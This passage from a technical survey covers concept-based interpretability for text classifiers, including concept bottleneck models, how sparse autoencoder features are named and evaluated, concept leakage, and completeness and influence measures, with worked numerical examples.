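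Experts can choose the concepts, and a language model can score each text on them. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) classify hate speech and counter speech, meaning replies that oppose hate. Their concepts are adjectives that social scientists compiled from the research literature and their own knowledge. For each adjective, the researchers ask the language model Llama 3.1 whether the adjective describes the text. They use the probability that the answer would begin with "yes" as the score, rather than having the model generate an answer, so the score is graded and is the same every time.

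The adjectives distinguish recognisable kinds of text within a coarse label. In a set of Reddit comments, the adjectives most relevant to "hate speech" included "sexist", "condescending", "mocking" and "degrading", so two comments with the same label can have quite different explanations.

A gate then decides how much of each score to let through:

z = sigmoid(W v) ⊙ v

Here v lists the adjective scores, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. A small network with one hidden layer computes the label from z. Because this network isn't linear, no single weight shows an adjective's contribution, unlike in the headline example. The explanations list the adjectives with the highest z, which shows how strongly each one passes the gate but not which label it favours. For a neutral comment about a train line in Chicago, the top ten included "insulting" and "condescending". These may have counted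 against "neutral", but the list doesn't show whether they did.

In one version, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also penalise adjectives relevant to more than one label. The penalty takes an adjective's average relevance to each label, multiplies the averages for every pair of labels, and adds up the products. An adjective with averages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 for three labels gets a penalty of 0.40 + 0.32 + 0.20 = 0.92, whereas one with averages of 0.8, 0 and 0 gets none. The explanations became shorter, but the penalty also favours adjectives that nearly repeat a label, such as "hateful", which was among the leading adjectives for "hate speech".

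Fifteen of the researchers' colleagues judged the top five adjectives for each of eight examples of counter speech. They rated 42% of the adjectives relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. The adjectives suited replies that stated facts (62% relevant) much better than replies that asked a question (25%), perhaps because a question's form matters more than its tone. The raters saw the predicted label, so their ratings measure how plausible the adjectives seemed as explanations, not how faithfully they reflect the classifier's reasoning.

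### Concepts at every layer

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, read concepts from all 12 layers of RoBERTa. At each layer, a small added module turns every token's hidden state into 56 concept activations, or 672 across the model. A gate can suppress a concept on tokens where it isn't relevant, and a weighted average over the tokens gives one set of activations per layer. Each label then has its own weighting of the layers. One concept's support for a label is

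support = a × c × w

where a is the label's weight on the layer, c is the concept's activation and w is the label's weight on the concept. All the supports plus a constant make up the label's score. Activations can be negative, so a layer weight of 0.4, an activation of −2 and a concept weight of −1.5 give a support of 1.2. In that case, the label gains from the opposite of whatever the concept's positive values represent.

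One AG News story reported that Czech mobile phone operators had been fined for breaking competition rules. The classifier labelled it "Sci/Tech" rather than "Business", with a probability of 78%. The concepts with the most support explain this choice. Ranjbar and colleagues had named them after technology products and communications operators, and removing them cut the probability of "Sci/Tech" to 21%.

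The architecture alone doesn't produce concepts like these. Ranjbar and colleagues trained a version with the same modules but without the extra losses that favour few, distinct concepts. On AG News, removing this version's most supportive concepts lowered the predicted label's probability by only 0.05 more than removing random ones, compared with 0.40 more when the extra losses were used. The difference was 0.31 for CB-LLM and 0.83 for HI-Concept, the post-hoc method from Zhao and colleagues, although HI-Concept's concepts overlapped far more with one another. By this measure, concepts found post hoc can therefore be more influential than concepts built into a classifier.

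### The cost in accuracy

A bottleneck can lose accuracy because it discards whatever its concepts don't capture. On AG News, the loss is large only for EDUCE, the oldest of the models.

| Model | Accuracy through concepts | Accuracy of an ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| EDUCE | 87.5% | 92.1% (LSTM) |
| ECO-Concept | 94.1% | 94.1% (RoBERTa) |
| CB-LLM, as run by Ranjbar and colleagues | 94.5% | 94.8% (RoBERTa) |
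| Gated Concept Adapters, trained together with RoBERTa | 94.4% | 94.8% (RoBERTa) |
| Gated Concept Adapters, added to a fine-tuned RoBERTa | 95.1% | 94.8% (RoBERTa) |

ECO-Concept matched or slightly exceeded RoBERTa on all seven of its datasets. The hate-speech model averaged an F1 score of 0.685 over five datasets, compared with 0.713 for the best ordinary classifier, a large multilingual version of RoBERTa. It scored higher than that classifier on two datasets but much lower (0.630 against 0.746) at sorting counter speech into seven types.

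The four AG News labels are fairly easy to tell apart. On GoEmotions, training Gated Concept Adapters together with RoBERTa lowered the average F1 score across labels from 0.523 to 0.459. Emotions with fewer than 100 test examples lost the most. Adding the adapters to a RoBERTa already trained on the task, and then keeping RoBERTa fixed, recovered most of the loss (0.509).

However, that last procedure weakens the case for the bottleneck, because the fine-tuned network may already have computed the label before the concept modules read its hidden states. The final prediction does come from the concept activations, but those activations may be derived from that label. The modules also don't change what passes from one layer to the next, and Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge that only the path to the final prediction goes through concepts.

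### Scores that carry more than their names

Researchers call the underlying problem leakage. *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes it as a concept revealing information about the input that isn't evident from inspecting the concept. High accuracy through a bottleneck therefore doesn't show that the named concepts are sufficient for the prediction, because their scores may contain other information.

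For example, suppose the concept "mentions a company" has an activation of 0.9 in business stories and 0.7 in technology stories, although all of them mention a company. If the score for "Business" is 10 times the activation and the score for "Sci/Tech" is fixed at 8, business stories score 9 for "Business" and technology stories score 7. The classifier then separates the labels perfectly, using a difference unrelated to the concept's name, and a reader would see the same explanation for both groups.

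Training the two stages together encourages this, since any information that helps predict the label reduces the loss. *Chat-CBM* (2025), which classifies images, trains the concept predictor separately from the label predictor for this reason. Separate training needs examples marked with the concepts, so it can't be used by EDUCE, ECO-Concept or Gated Concept Adapters, which discover their concepts while learning to predict the labels.

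Another remedy is to allow each concept only two values, present or absent, as EDUCE does. This removes the decimals, but leakage is still possible because two such concepts have four combinations, enough to encode all four AG News labels. Leakage could also come from the network that picks EDUCE's excerpts, because it reads the whole text first. It could learn to pick "the government said" in world news and some other phrase in business stories that also contain those words. The excerpts would still look alike, so the extra classifier wouldn't detect the leakage.

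*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual training objective. An ordinary bottleneck model learns to predict each concept from its score, which ensures that the score contains the concept but allows it to contain other information too. The paper proposes the Minimal CBM, which also predicts the score from the concept. If two stories both mention a company, their scores for "mentions a company" should then be the same, and the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 would count as an error.

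ECO-Concept's second phase works similarly, pulling attention towards marks that a language model made from the summary alone. But it covers only 100 texts per concept and reduces the mismatch without eliminating it. A stricter check would replace every activation with an independent judgement of whether the named concept is present, then measure how much accuracy falls.

### Concepts missing from the list

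A list of concepts proposed from the label names reflects what those names suggest, which may differ from what the data contain. For "World" news, a language model would probably list wars, elections and diplomacy, but not the "(AFP) AFP" mark that Le Bail and colleagues found. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which used GPT-3 to propose concepts for images, reports that the process is random and sometimes misses important concepts. Such lists can also stay close to the labels. In Ranjbar and colleagues' comparison on AG News, CB-LLM scored 0.82 on a measure of how closely concepts align with single labels, while the other models scored between 0.39 and 0.51.

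When a post-hoc explanation is missing a concept, it can hide a shortcut that the classifier uses. A bottleneck without a concept for the agency mark can't use that shortcut, unless the mark leaks in through another concept's score. This may be an advantage for someone who wants a classifier to decide only for sensible reasons, but it doesn't help to explain an existing classifier. When the missing concept is a good reason for a decision, the bottleneck makes more mistakes.

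Several recent methods therefore extend the list of concepts as they go. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, point out that a longer list covers more but takes more computation to score, so their method searches for concepts instead. A language model repeatedly suggests and scores new concepts, and a statistical procedure that allows for the language model's errors selects which to keep. Feng and colleagues report that the method outperformed other interpretable models and, in some settings, opaque ones.

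*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) makes completeness the explicit goal. The method adds concepts one at a time, choosing those that are both important for the label and identifiable in the text, until the set is complete. A small language model marks the concepts, so the method needs neither human annotators nor a large model such as GPT-4. Bhan and colleagues report clear gains over competing methods in completeness and in how accurately the model detects its concepts. The gain in detection accuracy matters because completeness alone could come from leakage.

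*AnyBottle* (2026) connects this approach with sparse autoencoders. It starts from a pool of unnamed concepts, such as an SAE's features, and an ordinary classifier trained on the same hidden states. In each round, it finds the texts where the bottleneck and the ordinary classifier disagree and adds the concept that best explains the disagreements. The bottleneck is also trained to predict from only the first few concepts selected, so an easy text may need only those, while a difficult one can use more. On six image and two text datasets, the bottlenecks stayed close to the ordinary classifier's accuracy with fewer concepts than competing methods. Since the pool comes from hidden states rather than label names, it could include an agency mark.

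### Who explains the scores?

Sun and colleagues object to Text Bottleneck Models because GPT-4 decides which concepts a text contains, and GPT-4 is itself opaque. The same objection applies to EDUCE, ECO-Concept and Gated Concept Adapters, which compute their concept activations with neural networks. A bottleneck shows how the concepts lead to the label but not how the model identified those concepts in the text, although EDUCE's excerpts and ECO-Concept's highlighted words give some indication.

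Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues accept that their method doesn't make the language model transparent, but argue that a person can easily check an adjective against a text without knowing how the model arrived at the score. One of their examples supports this. For a short insult posted in reply to a crude sexual remark, the leading adjectives included "sexist" and "gender discriminatory". The researchers noticed that these describe the earlier remark, which the language model was given as context, and not the insult itself.

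Checking is harder when a score is wrong only by degree. Li and Huai, who work with images, filter out unreliable concept annotations with a confidence threshold that they set on separate examples. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues instead varied the instructions to the language model. Telling it to answer as a linguist, a content moderator or another kind of expert made little difference, and the resulting scores had an average correlation of about 0.9. Adding a definition of each adjective changed the scores much more, and the new scores had a correlation with the original ones of 0.63 on a set of German tweets and 0.59 on YouTube comments. Yet the F1 score on the tweets fell only from 0.781 to 0.778. The classifier evidently predicted the labels about equally well from two rather different measurements of "insulting", so its accuracy does not show that either one matches what readers understand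 by the word.

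## Naming concepts and checking that they are coherent

Social scientists chose the adjectives in the hate-speech classifier, so these concepts had names from the start. A direction from a factorisation or a sparse autoencoder is a list of numbers, and someone has to work out what it represents from the texts that activate it. The name they give it can be wrong even when the direction has a large effect on the predicted label, and most readers will see only the name.

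### From activations to a name

The simplest way to name a direction is to read the texts that activate it most. If the top ten are about Wimbledon, the French Open and the Davis Cup, most people would name it "tennis". Highlighting the words whose removal lowers the activation most, as COCKATIEL does, makes it easier to see what the texts have in common. A word cloud shows the words from these texts, with the most common ones largest. It is quick to read but loses word order, so "good" may have come from "not good".

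Poché and colleagues instead give the classifier one word at a time and list the five words that activate the concept most. If the concept can have negative activations, they also list the five words with the lowest activations. This requires only the classifier, and the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of concepts. But the classifier was trained on whole texts, and no single word conveys a concept such as sarcasm.

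They also tried matching directions to a bank of candidate names. They prompted OpenAI's o1 model for concepts that might matter to the task and for sentences illustrating each one, then gave each direction the name whose sentences activated it most. If a direction's activation is 0.4 on sentences about takeovers, 1.9 on golf and 2.1 on tennis, it will be named "tennis", although "individual sports" might fit better. This method names every direction, even one that matches none of the candidates. It also can't produce a name like "news agency mark" unless o1 included it in the bank.

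In research on SAEs, a language model usually writes the name for each feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure, in which GPT-4o-mini receives up to 15 of the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to ten top examples and adds five from each quarter of the feature's non-zero activations. The extra examples should help with features like the one in SAEfarer that responded most strongly to nuclear weapons but more weakly to troops and international conflict in general.

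### Scoring a name by what it predicts

A fluent description can still be wrong, so researchers test whether a name predicts activations on new texts. Korznikov and colleagues give a separate GPT-4o-mini the name and 100 texts, of which 50 activate the feature and 50 are random texts that don't. The score is the share that the model sorts correctly, and guessing would give 0.5. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four tests of this general kind:

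| Test | What the scoring model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | estimates the feature's activation on each token | correlation with the true activations |
| Detection | picks out the texts that activate the feature | AUC |
| Fuzzing | judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the name | AUC |
| Purity | rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept | how consistently texts with the concept have the highest activations |

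The fuzzing instructions in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) include a feature for the "tight end" position in American football. One sentence has "tight end" marked, which fits the feature's name, while another has "about" and "men" marked, which don't. An example counts as correct only if every marked token fits the name.

A name can do well on such tests and still be too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to tennis stories in AG News, and a model names it "sports". All 50 active stories are about sports, so the scoring model sorts them correctly. About a quarter of AG News is about sports, so the scoring model will wrongly pick about 12 of the 50 inactive stories, and the name scores 88%. In a general collection where only 2% of texts are about sports, the scoring model would make about one mistake, and the same name would score 99%.

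*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a test that can catch this error. It adds texts on which the named feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. For the tennis feature, these would probably include stories about golf and athletics, which the name "sports" would wrongly include. The paper also uses two language models, each testing the names the other wrote.

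### Precision and recall

A good name needs precision (the notion is present when the concept is active) and recall (the concept is active when the notion is present). Suppose a "tennis" concept is active in 40 of the 7,600 AG News test stories, and 36 of those are about tennis. Its precision is 90%. If the test set contains 120 tennis stories, the concept misses 84 of them, so its recall is only 30%. When the concept is active, the story is fairly sure to be about tennis, but an inactive concept is very weak evidence that it isn't.

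Checking precision requires reading 40 stories, while checking recall requires finding the tennis stories among the other 7,560 and repeating that search for every other concept. Le Bail and colleagues concentrate on precision because nobody has labeled arbitrary texts for arbitrary concepts.

Such annotations sometimes exist in medicine. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, predicts the outcomes of clinical trials from their written plans, using features from a ready-made SAE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Shen checked the features against a collection of 1,000 trials in which experts had marked attributes such as pregnancy and allergy in the entry criteria. For each of 167 attributes, Shen picked the best single feature on half of the trials and scored it on the other half. Only 58 attributes had a feature with an F1 score above 0.5, although the SAE had 65,536 features. The tennis concept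 above, with 30% recall, would have an F1 score of 0.45.

Shen also tested names written by a language model. A second model received only a feature's name and had to pick out the passages on which the feature was active. A name passed if the second model's answers had a Matthews correlation of at least 0.7 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Of 11,082 names, 1,772 (16%) passed. Among names for the features most useful for predicting whether a trial would finish, 46% passed when the active passages were the strongest ones, but only 25% passed when weakly active passages were included. Many names evidently described only the feature's strong activations.

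Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimate a form of recall without names or annotations. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activate a feature, have it write ten similar ones, and measure the share of new excerpts that activate the feature, which they call its sensitivity. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, they find 1,347 features that score at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability. Of these, 82 have a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 have 0.2 or less.

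Poor quality doesn't explain why some imitation excerpts failed to activate a feature. Human raters, who didn't know where each excerpt came from, judged 79% of these excerpts "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples.

The 82 features are only 6% of the well-scoring ones, but the sample is skewed towards reliable features because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped responding to shortened examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the features they had drawn from that SAE. They found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, which may be an advantage for small SAEs such as ClassifSAE's, but they didn't study classifiers.

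### ConceptSim and SentenceSim

Le Bail and colleagues designed ConceptSim to avoid relying on human raters, whose judgements are hard to reproduce, or on a language model, whose judgements depend on the prompt. It measures how similar in meaning the texts that activate a concept are, and does not require the concept to have a name. Texts containing the same notion should resemble one another, so high similarity suggests high precision.

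The first step is to decide which texts count as active. Noise often pushes activations slightly above zero, so Le Bail and colleagues set the threshold using Jenks natural breaks, a method from map-making that divides a list of numbers into groups with as little spread inside each group as possible. Suppose a concept has activations of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.7 in six headlines. Splitting them after 0.3 leaves a total squared spread of 0.23. Moving 2.1 into the lower group would raise it to 2.99, so the last three headlines count as active.

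A sentence encoder, a small network that turns a sentence into one vector, then gives each active text s a vector e(s). ConceptSim is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of active texts:

ConceptSim = average of e(s) · e(s′) / (‖e(s)‖ ‖e(s′)‖)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example:

| Active headline | Vector |
|---|---|
| "Federer wins in straight sets" | (1, 0) |
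| "Williams reaches U.S. Open final" | (0.8, 0.6) |
| "Rain delays play at Wimbledon" | (0.6, 0.8) |

All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is the dot product. The pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so ConceptSim is 2.36 / 3 = 0.79. If the third headline were "Oil prices fall again", with the vector (0, 1), the similarities would be 0.8, 0 and 0.6, and ConceptSim would drop to 0.47.

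Le Bail and colleagues score a set of concepts by averaging the concepts' scores, weighting each concept by the number of pairs of texts in which it is active. Suppose one concept is active in 3 texts and scores 0.9, while another is active in 100 texts and scores 0.3. The simple average is 0.60, but the weighted average is 0.30 because the first concept has 3 pairs and the second has 4,950. The weighting prevents a few rare, narrow concepts from making the set look coherent. They also adjust for the average similarity of texts in each dataset. On this adjusted score, ClassifSAE's concepts were the most coherent for six of the seven classifiers, while ConceptSHAP's were slightly ahead for the Llama model.

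SentenceSim instead starts by listing each sentence's most active concepts, five in the experiments. SentenceSim(k) is the average similarity between sentences that share exactly k of these concepts, and it should rise with k if the concepts capture meaning. A rise alone is weak evidence, because even stories that share a concept as broad as "sports" are more similar to one another than random news stories are.

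Neither measure detects poor recall. The tennis concept that missed 84 of 120 tennis stories could have a very high ConceptSim, because the calculation leaves out the missed stories.

### Agreement with human judgement

Li and colleagues tested the measures against human ratings. They drew 100 neurons and 100 SAE features from the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Three people rated how understandable each concept was from 1 to 5, with separate ratings for the words that activate it and the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

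The raters agreed well. Kendall's τ averaged 0.77 for the activating words and 0.75 for the produced words. It is the share of concept pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so if there are no ties, 0.77 means they ordered about 88% of pairs the same way.

Li and colleagues then compared two automatic measures with these ratings. One is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of a concept's activating words. For the other, GPT-4 describes the concept and predicts its activations from the description. The table gives their correlations with the ratings of the activating words:

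| Automatic measure | Kendall | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of words | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Language-model score | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Word similarity and the language-model score match human ratings about equally well, but the language-model score cost around $1 per concept. It also fell short of the 0.9 correlation between two runs that Li and colleagues require of a reliable measure, perhaps because the model's output is partly random. Random error lowers correlations, so a steadier version of the score might match human ratings better than word similarity does.

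The same threshold applies to consistency across different parts of the data, which they measure with Cronbach's α:

α = J / (J − 1) × (1 − sum of the parts' variances / variance of their total)

J is the number of parts. Two older measures, based on how often words occur together, fell below 0.9 here. The threshold is less strict than it seems when J is large. For example, with ten parts of equal variance and an average correlation of only 0.5, α is 0.91.

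Readability, the study's term for how understandable a concept is, correlated only weakly (0.0 to 0.3) with measures of faithfulness, which is how much the output changes when the concept changes. A concept that is easy to name may therefore have little effect on the output. All these results come from models that predict the next token (Pythia, with GPT-2 as a check), not from sentence classifiers. The correlation could be higher in a news classifier, where a coherent topic is also likely to affect the label.

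Le Bail and colleagues cite the agreement with human ratings in support of ConceptSim, but Li and colleagues compared single words, whereas ConceptSim compares whole sentences. A sentence's vector probably depends mostly on its topic. Sarcastic tweets about trains, football and the weather would then be far apart, so a concept that detected sarcasm perfectly could have a low ConceptSim. Concepts that detect negation should have the same problem, although comparing single words might avoid it, since "not", "never" and "no" are similar words.

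This weakness is inferred from how such encoders work and has not been measured, but it would affect some of the concepts most worth finding. The "(AFP) AFP" mark can appear on a story about any subject, and "#not" can end a tweet about anything. Keeping only the concepts with a high ConceptSim might discard shortcuts like these.

### Names that hold for one dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran four collections of sentences through BERT without fine-tuning it and took the final hidden state of the CLS token. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported events, such as one in the Battle of Britain. Those from novels described people taking something out of a coat, a pocket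 or a briefcase. Each group on its own suggests a clear name for the neuron, but the three names have nothing in common.

The neuron wasn't unusual. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets but in only 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

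Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how the hidden states are arranged. Each collection occupies its own region, and within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours, so they share a subject even if the direction doesn't represent it. The annotators' tendency to find patterns also contributed. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets.

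Some researchers recommend testing a name on several datasets. A name that holds for news may be enough to explain the labels of a classifier that sorts only news, but it becomes unreliable when somebody uses that classifier on blog posts or tweets. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) aims to reduce the dependence on examples by generating a description from the feature's internal representation, though it still checks its reference descriptions against texts that activate the features. It rejects features whose marked words have unrelated meanings, and it treats vague descriptions such as "things" or "important words" as suspect.

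Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, with a pattern in 82% of the sets. A clear name is therefore poor evidence that the classifier represents the concept at all, and testing on more datasets doesn't solve this problem.

Korznikov and colleagues found something similar in SAEs. They trained one whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values, and the names of its features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. But they still trained the encoder, which determines which texts activate each feature, and a name's score depends on those texts. When they fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the features had names that scored above 0.7.

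Shen's results suggest that a test of names should include weakly active passages as well as the strongest ones. When the active passages were the strongest ones, 20% of the names for random directions passed, compared with 46% for SAE features. When weakly active passages were included, the figures fell to 4% and 25%. Random directions can have coherent top examples, but the passages that activate them weakly rarely fit the same name.

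### The reliability of automatic scores

A score is of little use for choosing concepts if it changes every time someone repeats the test. Van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 SAE features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

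If scores have a variance of 0.03 between features and 0.01 between runs for a single feature, the ICC is 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues consider 0.75 good and anything below 0.50 poor. The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first, then for the larger Apertus-8B.

| What changes between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
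| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Model that writes the name | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the name | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a name changed the scores little except in fuzzing, but drawing new examples from the same texts changed them almost completely. A low ICC between collections may reflect a real difference between them, since a feature can be specific to one kind of text. But scores from two general collections of web text also disagreed, and that explanation is less convincing there.

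Average scores hid this instability. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections. Yet for every test except fuzzing, the ten best features in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that these choices together affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did, so a small difference between two published averages may come from the testing procedure. Comparing the names doesn't reveal the instability either, because they stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot.

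An explanation of a label depends on a few particular concepts, so a stable average across all concepts is not enough. A classifier with 20 concepts has much less need for sampling than an SAE with a million features. A language model could check all 7,600 AG News test stories against all 20 names in 152,000 short queries. This would remove sampling error from the choice of stories and provide estimates of both precision and recall, though both would depend on the model recognising each named concept correctly.

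## Testing whether the concepts carry the decision

A concept can have an accurate name and still have no effect on the predicted label. Bolukbasi and colleagues found clear patterns even in random directions, which a model is not especially likely to use. To find out which concepts a classifier uses, researchers change its hidden states and observe the effect on its predictions. They check whether the full set of concepts is enough to reproduce the predictions (completeness) and how much removing one concept changes a prediction (influence).

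### Completeness

Yeh and colleagues express completeness as a score:

η = (accuracy through the concepts − r) / (accuracy of the classifier − r)

where r is the accuracy of random guessing. The accuracy through the concepts is how often the classifier gives the true label when it works from the reconstructed hidden state. Their IMDB classifier was right 90% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The score of 0.97 for its four concepts therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8% through the concepts.

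Accuracy against the true labels can stay the same even when predictions change. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and the reconstruction corrects its ten mistakes but makes ten new ones. Accuracy is still 90%, so completeness is 1, although 20 predictions have changed. Recovery accuracy (RAcc) compares the new labels with the classifier's original labels, and here it is 80%.

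RAcc is the more suitable measure because an explanation concerns the predicted label, but it doesn't correct for chance agreement. If a classifier labels 70% of tweets non-offensive, a reconstruction that returned the same hidden state for every tweet could have an RAcc of 70%.

Both measures leave out how closely the reconstruction matches the original hidden state. Le Bail and colleagues prefer this for classifiers because a hidden state also contains information that later layers discard.

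Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts, but it can depend on a single one. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, knowing all but one of them predicts the answer no better than chance. Completeness is then 0, and adding the last concept raises it to 1. They also point out that a complete set can consist of concepts that make no sense to people, in which case the classifier may rely on notions that are hard to explain.

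### Removing one concept

Researchers usually measure influence by setting one concept's activation to zero, rebuilding the hidden state and comparing the predictions before and after. Le Bail and colleagues define three measures. The label-flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes. The accuracy change is the difference in accuracy, ignoring its sign. The total variation distance (TVD) compares the probabilities:

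TVD = ½ × the sum over labels of |p(label) before − p(label) after|

Li and colleagues instead remove the concept from the original hidden state. They look for the smallest change that brings the activation to zero, which for a linear concept is

h′ = h − (v · h / v · v) v

The invented story about a bid for a software company had the hidden state (2, −1, 3). It scored 3.5 for "Business", 3.7 for "Sci/Tech" and −1 for "Sports". Its activation along the "corporate takeover" direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), was 3.6. Removing this concept gives h′ = (−0.16, −1, 0.12), with scores of −0.1, 0.1 and −1. The label is still "Sci/Tech", but its probability falls from 55% to 46%, and the probability of "Sports" rises from under 1% to 15%. The TVD is 0.15.

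Removing the "software" direction, (−0.6, 0, 0.8), from the original state changes the scores to 3.74, 2.79 and −1. The label flips to "Business", and the TVD is 0.27. The flip rate counts only changes of label, while TVD also measures changes in confidence.

The change in accuracy can be zero even when many labels flip, for example when removing a concept makes 30 correct labels wrong and 30 wrong labels correct. Le Bail and colleagues got the same ranking of extraction methods from all three measures, but the choice of measure can matter more for individual concepts. Li and colleagues applied several measures of this general kind to concepts from a small language model and found an average correlation of only about 0.5 between the measures.

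A concept's influence also means little if the set of concepts is incomplete. When Zhao and colleagues trained HI-Concept without its reconstruction loss, removing a concept changed recovery accuracy by 17.41 percentage points on average, compared with 10.54 for the full method. But this larger effect was on a reconstruction that often disagreed with the classifier.

### Global and conditional influence

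An average over all texts undervalues concepts that are rarely active. Suppose a "hostages" concept is active in 50 of 1,000 sentences, and removing it flips the label of 30 of them. Its global flip rate is 30/1,000, or 3%. Its conditional flip rate, which counts only the sentences where it is active, is 30/50, or 60%. Another concept is active in all 1,000 sentences, and removing it flips 40 labels. It scores 4% on both measures, so it ranks above "hostages" on the global rate but far below it on the conditional rate.

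Le Bail and colleagues take the distinction between global and conditional influence from research on cause and effect. Economists studying a training programme, for instance, distinguish its average effect on everyone from its effect on the people who took part. Conditional influence is useful for explaining why a particular story got its label, since only the concepts active in that story could explain the label. Global influence is more informative for describing what the classifier does in general.

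Conditional influence has its own weakness because it ignores how often a concept is active. A concept that is active in only two sentences scores 100% if it flips both. In a simple average over concepts, it counts as much as one that is active in half the dataset.

### Dividing the credit

Removing one concept from a full set can mislead when concepts overlap. If two concepts carry the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so both appear useless. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoid this by averaging how much a concept adds over every order in which the concepts could join the set.

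Suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.6, B alone has 0.5, and the two together have 0.9. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. B adds 0.5 or 0.3, so its value is 0.4. The table compares this case with two extreme ones.

| Relation between A and B | A alone | B alone | Both | Loss from removing A | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
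|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial overlap | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Same information | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Useful only together | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For m concepts, Yeh and colleagues define the value of concept i as

s_i = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

where S runs over all sets of the other concepts and |S| is the number of concepts in S. ConceptSHAP was originally the name of this score. The score is the only way of dividing the credit that meets four conditions. The values add up to the completeness of the full set, interchangeable concepts get equal values, a concept that never adds anything gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two completeness scores are the same weighted sum of the separate values.

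The cost grows quickly. Four concepts have 16 possible subsets, but 20 concepts have 1,048,576, so exact values are practical only for small sets.

The published values for the four IMDB concepts are 0.280 for blunt criticism, 0.306 for milder complaints, 0.174 for mild positivity and 0.141 for enthusiastic praise. They add up to 0.90, but the first condition requires 0.97, so at least one of the published figures must be approximate. Milder complaints rank first, even though adding typical phrases of blunt criticism to a review lowered its score much more than adding milder complaints did. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the blunt one can't account for. A concept can therefore strongly affect the output but contribute less to completeness than one that covers the difficult cases.

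### When contributions add up to the score

These Shapley values describe a whole dataset. Explaining a single story requires each concept's contribution to that story's score, and ideally the contributions add up to the score. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) shows when they do. Its framework covers any method with an encoder and a decoder, including sparse autoencoders.

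They consider three definitions of a contribution. Insertion starts with every activation at zero and measures how the score changes when one concept gets its real value. Occlusion starts with the real activations and sets one to zero. Gradient-times-input multiplies the activation by the score's sensitivity to it. All three give the same answer if the decoder and the rest of the classifier only add up weighted inputs and constants. In that case,

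score(ĥ) = b + Σ_i a_i (w · d_i)

where a_i is a concept's activation, d_i is its decoder direction, w contains the label's weights and b is the score when every activation is zero. Each term in the sum is one concept's contribution.

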